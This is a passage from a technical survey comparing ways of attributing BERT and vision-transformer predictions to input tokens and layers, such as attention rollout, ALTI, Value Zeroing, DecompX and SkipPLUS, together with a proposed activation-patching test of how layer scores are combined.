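Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all multiply together one matrix per layer, yet ALTI scores three to four times as high as rollout. This test uses the model's own predictions, unlike the correlations with saliency. The result is the clearest evidence that rollout's poor results on BERT come mostly from its choice of matrices.

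Ferrando and colleagues also compared distance with length, using Euclidean distance for both and keeping everything else the same. Distance did better on SST-2, scoring 0.300 against 0.134 for length. But both versions include only the first normalisation. Leaving out the second had ruined the length-based scores in GlobEnc's test, so it may explain part of the gap. ALTI seems less sensitive to this choice, because adding the second normalisation made almost no difference to it.

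ALTI and vector length both lose the sign of negative contributions. ALTI gives "like" a score of zero, whereas length would count it as a positive contribution. ALTI also stops at the final [CLS] vector and ignores the classifier, so its scores would be the same for the labels "positive" and "negative".

### Value Zeroing: remove a token and compare

Instead of splitting a vector into parts, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* measures what changes when one token contributes nothing. To score token j's effect on token i in a layer, Value Zeroing sets j's value vector to zero in every head and recomputes the layer's output for i:

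Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(x̃ᵢ without j, x̃ᵢ)

The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights do too. Deleting the token would redistribute its attention among the others, and the score would mix the effect of that redistribution with the effect of losing the token's content. Because the method compares complete layer outputs, it covers the feed-forward network and both normalisation steps without approximating them.

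*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested Value Zeroing on grammatical agreement, where we know which word should matter. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", BERT has to choose a plural verb because the subject is "pictures", not "hat". Value Zeroing highlighted "pictures", while the gradient methods tended to highlight "hat". Replacing "pictures" with an unknown-word marker lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99.

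Over about 2,100 test sentences, the study compared rolled-out scores with blank-out scores. The table lists the average rank correlations for BERT before and after fine-tuning on the task:

| Rolled-out scores | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
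| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing comes first, but all the correlations are low, partly because of the task. If only one word matters, the order of the others is mostly noise. In a ten-token sentence, a method that always ranked the right word first and ordered the other nine at random would average a correlation of only 0.27.

GlobEnc's result is harder to dismiss. Its scores had a correlation above 0.7 with saliency on three classification tasks, but here they do no better than chance. The tasks differ, and the scores here explain the prediction at a hidden word rather than at [CLS]. The reference they are compared against also differs. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* argues that gradients are an unreliable reference because different versions of them often disagree. High agreement with saliency is therefore not enough on its own to show that GlobEnc's scores are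 faithful.

Value Zeroing has its own weakness when rollout combines its scores. It leaves the residual connection in place, so a token's score for itself reflects only its attention to itself, not the large part of its vector that passes straight through. The GlobEnc results show that leaving out that part can make rollout's product much less useful.

### Making the product depend on the class

None of these matrices contain any information about which class we want to explain. Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced two methods in 2021 that add it through gradients. The simpler one, GAE, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, replaces negative results with zero and averages over the heads:

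Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

R = (I + Ā₁₂)(I + Ā₁₁) ⋯ (I + Ā₁)

Suppose [CLS] gives a weight of 0.3 to "not" and 0.5 to "like", and the gradients of the "negative" score are 2 and −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.5. The negative product is set to 0, so "not" gets 0.6 and "like" gets 0. For the "positive" score, the gradients are different and "like" may get the higher value. The other method, TransAtt, works the same way but replaces the attention weight with a score from layer-wise relevance propagation.

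The gradient also changes how the layers combine. If a deep layer's attention has no effect on the class score, its gradients are zero and its factor is the identity matrix, which leaves the scores from the layers below unchanged. Three such layers with uniform attention would preserve the whole [CLS] row, while standard rollout would preserve 12.5% of it. The method would also discount most of BERT's attention to [SEP] in the deeper layers, because the gradients for that attention are very small.

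The balance between attention and the residual connection is still arbitrary, though. With two layers, the product is I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁. If we double all the class scores, their ranking stays the same, but the two middle terms double and the last one quadruples, so the explanation gives more weight to long paths.

In the earlier tests on BERT, TransAtt mostly beat rollout and GAE at least matched AttCAT, so a product of layers can work well when it reflects the class. Those tests don't show how much of the improvement comes from measuring mixing better and how much from taking the class into account.

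### DecompX: carry the vectors through

All the methods so far reduce each layer to a table with one number for each pair of tokens before combining the layers. This loses information even if every number is accurate. Suppose that after layer 1, the vector at "like" is (3, 3), of which (3, 0) came from "not" and (0, 3) from "like" itself. Measured by length, each word contributes half. If [CLS] then uses only the first coordinate of this vector in layer 2, all the information it takes from the vector came from "not". Rollout would still split the credit equally, because its matrices don't record which word supplied which coordinate.

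Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. At every layer, they store each token's embedding as a sum with one part for each of the N input tokens:

xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ⇐ₖ

They then pass every part through the next layer separately:

1. In the attention step, the part of token i's output that belongs to input k is Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼ⇐ₖ Wʰ, where Wʰ combines the head's value and output matrices. It collects whatever came from k at any position.
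2. The residual connection adds the part of i's incoming vector that belongs to k. The normalisation steps use the same rescaling as in GlobEnc.
3. In the feed-forward network, the nonlinear function acts on the full sum. DecompX divides the function's output by its input and multiplies every part by that ratio. If the function turns 4 into 2, each part is halved.
4. The learned constants, or biases, don't come from any token. DecompX shares them out among the parts, giving more to those that are long and point along the same line as the bias.
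5. The classifier is another small network, so the same steps turn the parts of the final [CLS] vector into one number per input token and class. These numbers add up to the class score.

The scores therefore depend on the class and can be positive or negative. They also account for subtraction. In the earlier two-token example, where attention subtracts 5 from a token that starts at 0, DecompX gives the other token's contribution as −5.

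Modarressi and colleagues compared the methods on fine-tuned BERT-base models by masking the top-scored tokens. QNLI tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The table lists AOPC, where higher is better:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
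| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX led by a wide margin on all four datasets. It also did best at finding the words that are enough for a prediction. When only its top 10% of tokens were kept on SST-2, accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%, compared with 7.34 points for the next best vector-based method and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

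Some of DecompX's lead has nothing to do with how it combines the layers. It is the only method in the table with signed scores, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced the integrated gradients to lengths, which have no sign. Signs help on AOPC, as they did for AttCAT. Removing the classifier step from DecompX lowered its AOPC more than removing the feed-forward networks or the biases did.

Modarressi and colleagues therefore also ran a fairer comparison. They removed the classifier step from DecompX, scored each token by the length of its part of the final [CLS] vector, and compared the results with the version of GlobEnc that includes feed-forward networks. The main remaining difference is that DecompX carries vectors through the layers, while GlobEnc multiplies numbers. DecompX still had a clearly higher AOPC, even when they also left out the feed-forward networks and biases.

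Multiplying single numbers across layers loses information because each number replaces a vector. This loss occurs in deep layers as well as shallow ones. Enough information remains for ALTI to outperform integrated gradients on SST-2 and HateXplain in the same tests, even though it multiplies 12 matrices of these numbers.

DecompX has limits too. Its credits for the feed-forward network add up to the correct output, but each word's share may not reflect its effect. Suppose "not" contributes 2 and "like" contributes −3, and the activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. The input is their sum, −1, so the output is 0 and both words get zero credit, although removing "like" would raise the output to 2. DecompX also takes the attention weights as given. If the only effect of "not" were to make [CLS] attend to "like", all the credit would go to "like".

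## Which layers should count, and how can the choice be tested?

Most of the methods described so far combine scores from all of BERT's layers. Several newer ones leave some layers out, but they differ in which ones. The strongest case for skipping the shallow layers comes from image classifiers.

### Methods that skip the early layers

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, took attribution methods developed for text and applied them to vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of a picture. The methods worked poorly, mainly because of how they combine the layers, according to Mehri and colleagues. Their first remedy, PLUS, runs a method repeatedly, starting one layer higher each time, and adds up the results:

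PLUS = A(f₀, x₀) + A(f₁, x₁) + … + A(f_(L−1), x_(L−1))

Here L is the number of layers, xₗ is the set of vectors after l layers, fₗ is the part of the network above them, and A is the attribution method. AttCAT is one such sum. SkipPLUS leaves out the first half of the terms, so in a 12-layer model it uses only the vectors after layers 6 to 11.

They tested this on 5,000 photographs with two models and on 2,000 bone X-rays with a third. DecompX starting from the first layer produced noisy maps of the important patches. With SkipPLUS, DecompX clearly beat the original version, except when patches were added one by one for the larger photograph model, where it was only competitive. They found the midpoint by dropping the early layers one at a time, not from theory, and it was one of two good starting points.

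Their other reason is that products of small numbers shrink toward zero. ALTI replaces negative contributions with zero. On the 12-layer photograph model, its product was almost entirely zeros and did worse than a random ranking. On the larger model, ALTI was competitive, but GlobEnc's scores vanished. GAE also multiplies layers, but its scores didn't vanish on any of the three models.

Skipping the first layers changes which position gets the credit, but those layers still contribute to the prediction, because the vectors after layer 6 contain what they added. In the earlier two-layer network, "plot" takes in half of "dull" in layer 1. SkipPLUS would use only the vectors after layer 1 and give "plot" 4 points and "dull" 1, although removing "dull" lowers the output more. This kind of error may be harmless in a photograph, where the credit stays on the dog if the patches showing its ear and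 nose exchange information, but in a sentence the credit could move from "not" to "like".

Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers*, also drop the early layers, but they keep rollout's product:

R = (A₁₂ + I)(A₁₁ + I) ⋯ (A₇ + I)

They use it to save bandwidth. A small 12-layer model on a user's device picks the important patches of a picture, and a large model on a server classifies the picture from those patches. The small model's attention was noisy in the early layers, concentrated on the main object in the middle ones and drifted towards parts of the background in the last ones. To choose a starting layer, they had the small model select 60, 80 or 100 of the 196 patches and measured how often the large model was right. Starting at layer 7 worked best. For two bigger versions of the small model, they chose layers 5 and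 7.

This layer-selective rollout beat full rollout and last-layer attention with all three small models, and it roughly matched GAE without gradients. But Im and colleagues varied only the first layer of the range. They kept layer 12 because it directly shapes the vector the classifier reads, so they didn't test whether the drift towards the background does any harm. Their measure also doesn't establish faithfulness, because a patch that helps the large model recognise a dog may have played no part in the small model's prediction.

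### The opposite choice

Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, use the first two thirds of the layers. To score a patch, they take its hidden states and those of its neighbours from the original picture and insert them into the model while it processes a blank image. The score is the resulting probability of the class. They argue that the early layers usefully group the patches of one object, whereas the late layers mix in the background.

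Their main measure subtracts a deletion score from an insertion score, so higher is better. On a 24-layer vision transformer, their method scored 30.8 and rollout scored −11.6. On DINOv2, the scores were 37.0 and 10.9, respectively. These results support the method as a whole, but not specifically its choice of layers. The last third of the network still runs and processes the inserted states as usual. "Leaving out" a layer therefore means something different here than in SkipPLUS, which may explain how two researchers could work on both.

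Other image methods use different ranges. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) settled on layers 4 to 12 for its smaller models and 8 to 24 for its larger ones. *FocusViT* has no fixed range and selects layers by how faithful the explanations are on validation data.

### Why this may not carry over to BERT

All of these results come from image models, and Mehri and colleagues leave text to future work. The results may depend on the kind of model, since ALTI's product did worse than chance on their 12-layer image model but outperformed integrated gradients in Ferrando and colleagues' tests on BERT.

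The shallow layers may also matter more for explaining BERT. Rolled-out scores in *GlobEnc* changed little after the first few layers, and SkipPLUS and layer-selective rollout would drop those first layers. Conti and colleagues argued for relying on BERT's first layers, though they didn't measure the effect on predictions.

### Integrated gradients inside the network

Instead of choosing layers by trial and error, we could try to calculate how much each one contributes. Integrated gradients can be extended for this purpose. For an input x and a baseline x′, the score of input number i is

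IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its real value. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, applied the same idea to numbers inside the network and called the result conductance. If y is one number in a hidden layer, its conductance is

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

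The input still moves in a straight line, but the score now depends on how y changes and how the output responds to y. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that this equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its values take as the input moves.

For example, a network might have two tokens, "dull" with the value 2 and "plot" with the value 1, and a baseline of zero for both. Layer 1 adds "plot" to "dull", so "dull" becomes 3 and "plot" stays at 1. The output step caps "dull" at 1.5 and adds "plot", which gives 2.5. As the inputs grow from zero to their full values, the layer 1 value at "dull" reaches the cap halfway. The gradient of the output with respect to that value is therefore 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, and its conductance is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

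| | "dull" | "plot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients at the input | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Conductance at layer 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Plain gradient times value at layer 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Conductance accounts for the whole output, while the plain gradient misses the capped number. But its total is the same at both levels, as in the earlier two-layer network, and would be the same at every layer of a deeper network. Conductance can therefore show which positions carry the evidence at a given depth, but its totals can't show that one layer matters more than another.

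Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for a software library, computes conductance at all 12 layers of a BERT-base model fine-tuned to find answers in a passage. It tests only one question, "What is important to us?", for which the predicted answer begins with "to include". The score of "what" rises from layer 1 to layer 9 and then declines, while "to", where the answer starts, scores highest in the last two layers. The tutorial rescales each layer's vector of scores to the same length before plotting it, so only the pattern within a layer is meaningful.

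### Scores within a layer

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, apply integrated gradients to one BERT layer at a time. (LIG stands for Layer-wise Integrated Gradients.) The function they explain isn't a class score but the distance that a token's new vector moves from its baseline:

Fⱼ(α) = ‖zⱼ(α) − zⱼ(0)‖

where zⱼ is the vector that leaves the layer at position j. The scores of all the tokens entering the layer add up to the full distance, so dividing by it gives shares that sum to one.

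Suzuki and colleagues ran BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,700 sentences and computed these shares in two ways. The first method treats the layer as a whole. The second computes separate scores for attention and for the rest of the layer, multiplies them for each head, and adds up the results. With the best baseline, the two lists of shares differed by an average distance of 0.214, about the distance between a 65/35 split and a 50/50 split. With an all-zero baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769, but they warn against comparing the two figures directly because the baseline also affects the scale.

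The best baseline starts every token at the vector of the token being explained, so that token's own vector doesn't move and its share is always zero. This is a drawback because rollout needs that share to work well, as *GlobEnc* showed. Suzuki and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the missing share but don't establish which is right. Their scores might eventually provide better matrices for rollout, but on their own they don't measure what a layer contributes to a prediction.

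### Dividing the probability among the layers

Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, does divide a prediction among the layers, in decoder models, which predict the next token of a text. The method applies the model's output step to the vector at each layer, as if that layer were the last. This gives a probability pₗ for the token that the model finally predicts. Integrating the gradient of this probability along the line from one layer's vector to the next gives exactly pₗ − pₗ₋₁. The scores therefore form a telescoping sum, in which everything cancels except the two ends:

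(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_L − p_(L−1)) = p_L − p₀

The starting value p₀ comes from the average vector of the text. Suppose the probability is 0.10 at the start, 0.15 at layer 4, 0.60 at layer 8 and 0.95 at layer 12. If we score only these three layers, they get 0.05, 0.45 and 0.35, which add up to 0.85.

Nguyen illustrates this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." For the word "is", layer 13 gets 0.753 of a total of 1.000. For "anoi", the second part of "Hanoi", the last layer, layer 16, gets the largest score, 0.59.

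An exact sum doesn't guarantee that each layer gets the right credit. In the earlier example, information from "not" passes to "like" in layer 3 and then to [CLS] in layer 9. If IG-Lens were applied to the [CLS] vector of a BERT classifier in this case, layer 3 would get no credit for the step that made the prediction possible, because the probability read from [CLS] changes only at layer 9. IG-Lens would therefore obscure the shallow layer's contribution more than rollout does. Nguyen accepts this limitation in exchange for an exact sum and proposes checking the scores by disabling layers, but doesn't report such a test.

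Removing layers from the model captures their indirect effects. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this to estimate Shapley values, which average a layer's effect on performance over many combinations of the other layers. To save time, it removes at most four layers at once. The values measure a layer's importance to the model's performance in general and don't explain individual predictions.

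*LAYA* (Vessio, 2025) instead builds layer weights into image classifiers. The output step uses a weighted sum of vectors from all the layers, with weights that depend on the image. But each weight reflects only a layer's direct contribution to the output, because the last layer's vector also depends on the earlier layers. BERT's standard classifier has no such weights.

### What the usual tests miss

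Besides creating unnatural inputs, deletion tests can miss tokens the model used, because removing those tokens may not change the answer. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call this hindsight bias in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* They trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. It was right more than 99% of the time, which required counting all the 8s and 1s, but a search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer leaves a single 8.

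Adding tokens to an empty input also has a problem, because a good explanation may score little better than a random order. Mehri and colleagues found that even a random order scored well on such tests, since their image models can recognise a picture from a few scattered patches.

Comparing scores with gradients favours methods that use gradients, and interventions can have the same bias. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off individual filters in an image classifier and measured the drop in the class score. The drops correlated at 0.92 with gradient times activation and at 0.79 with conductance. They attribute the difference to the test, since switching off one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. When they used the scores to choose five filters for a new classifier, conductance led by 68.9% to 56.9%.

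Besides these biases, deletion tests and comparisons with input gradients evaluate only token scores, so a good result can't show that a method credited the shallow layers correctly. If two methods produce the same token scores, they have the same AOPC, even if one traces the evidence to layer 2 and the other to layer 11. Even *Contrast-CAT*'s layer ablation measured only how the number of layers affects the final token scores.

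### A test that isolates the combining rule

To find out whether multiplication is at fault, we have to keep the scores within each layer fixed and change only the rule that combines them. The earlier two-layer rollout example shows how much the rule can matter. All three rows here use the same two matrices:

| Combining rule | "not" | "like" |
|---|---|---|
| Product of both layers | 0.245 | 0.250 |
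| Average of the two [CLS] rows | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Layer 2 only | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The product treats the words as almost equal, while the other rules rank "like" well above "not". To judge which is right, we need a reference that doesn't come from any of these rules.

Activation patching can provide one. Run BERT on "i do not like this movie" and on "i do also like this movie". Then run the first sentence again, but replace the vector at one position and one layer with the corresponding vector from the second sentence. The layers above recompute their outputs, and we record how far the probability of "negative" falls. With eight positions and 13 sets of vectors, this takes 104 runs. Some invented results show how to read them:

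| Vector replaced after | "not" | "like" | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Layer 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The first and last rows follow from the set-up, because the sentences differ in only one position at layer 0 and the classifier reads only [CLS] at layer 12. Only the rows in between are informative. In this example, much of the evidence has moved from "not" to "like" by layer 4.

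We can then use each combining rule to predict each row. For layer 4, we apply the rule to the scores from layers 5 to 12, and for layer 0 we use all twelve. If multiplication hides the shallow layers, the product should match the interventions about as well as the sum does near the output, but less well than the sum as we include more shallow layers. If the shallow layers only add noise, leaving them out should improve the match at layer 0. The test needs many sentence pairs that don't all differ in the same words, and it should compare the size of the effects, because rollout's scores have no sign. Any bias of the interventions towards gradients matters less here, since every rule starts from the same scores.

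*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) uses patching to measure an effect for every combination of token and layer in language models, and notes that adding random noise to the input can make it unnatural. Swapping in a different word avoids much of this problem. Estimating the effects from gradients would be faster, but the estimates can be far off when the network responds very nonlinearly, so *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) treats actual patching as the reference.

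Replacing a hidden state also shows only where the evidence is, not which layer put it there. To test layer 3 itself, we would replace only what that layer adds to the vectors. Replacing one position at a time can miss redundant evidence, as blank-out can, so some runs should replace several positions together.

No study seems to have carried out this whole test on BERT or a newer text encoder. The closest is by Mehri and colleagues, who kept the layer scores from attention, GlobEnc and ALTI but replaced the product with a sum (PLUS or SkipPLUS). The sums generally did better, though switching to a sum made little difference for GAE. They judged the results by inserting and deleting patches and by how well the scores outlined objects, rather than by intervening on hidden states. On BERT, *GlobEnc* kept the product and changed the scores.

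De Cao and colleagues come closest to the interventions. One version of their method, DiffMask, replaces as many hidden states as possible at a chosen layer with a learned baseline while keeping the model's output nearly the same. In the digit-counting network, they could work out the correct credit for the hidden states, which is an equal share for every 8 and 1. DiffMask matched it with an average divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.27 for integrated gradients. (On this scale, 0 is a perfect match and the maximum is 0.69.)

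They also used DiffMask to analyse fine-tuned BERT models, though not to compare ways of combining layer scores. In one example, a 24-layer model was asked where the Broncos, a football team, practised, and the passage also named the hotel where they stayed. DiffMask uses a small network to predict from the hidden states which input words the model could do without. This network could rule out the hotel only once it had the states from layers 13 to 16, which suggests that a network of this kind can't identify the words that matter from the shallow layers alone.
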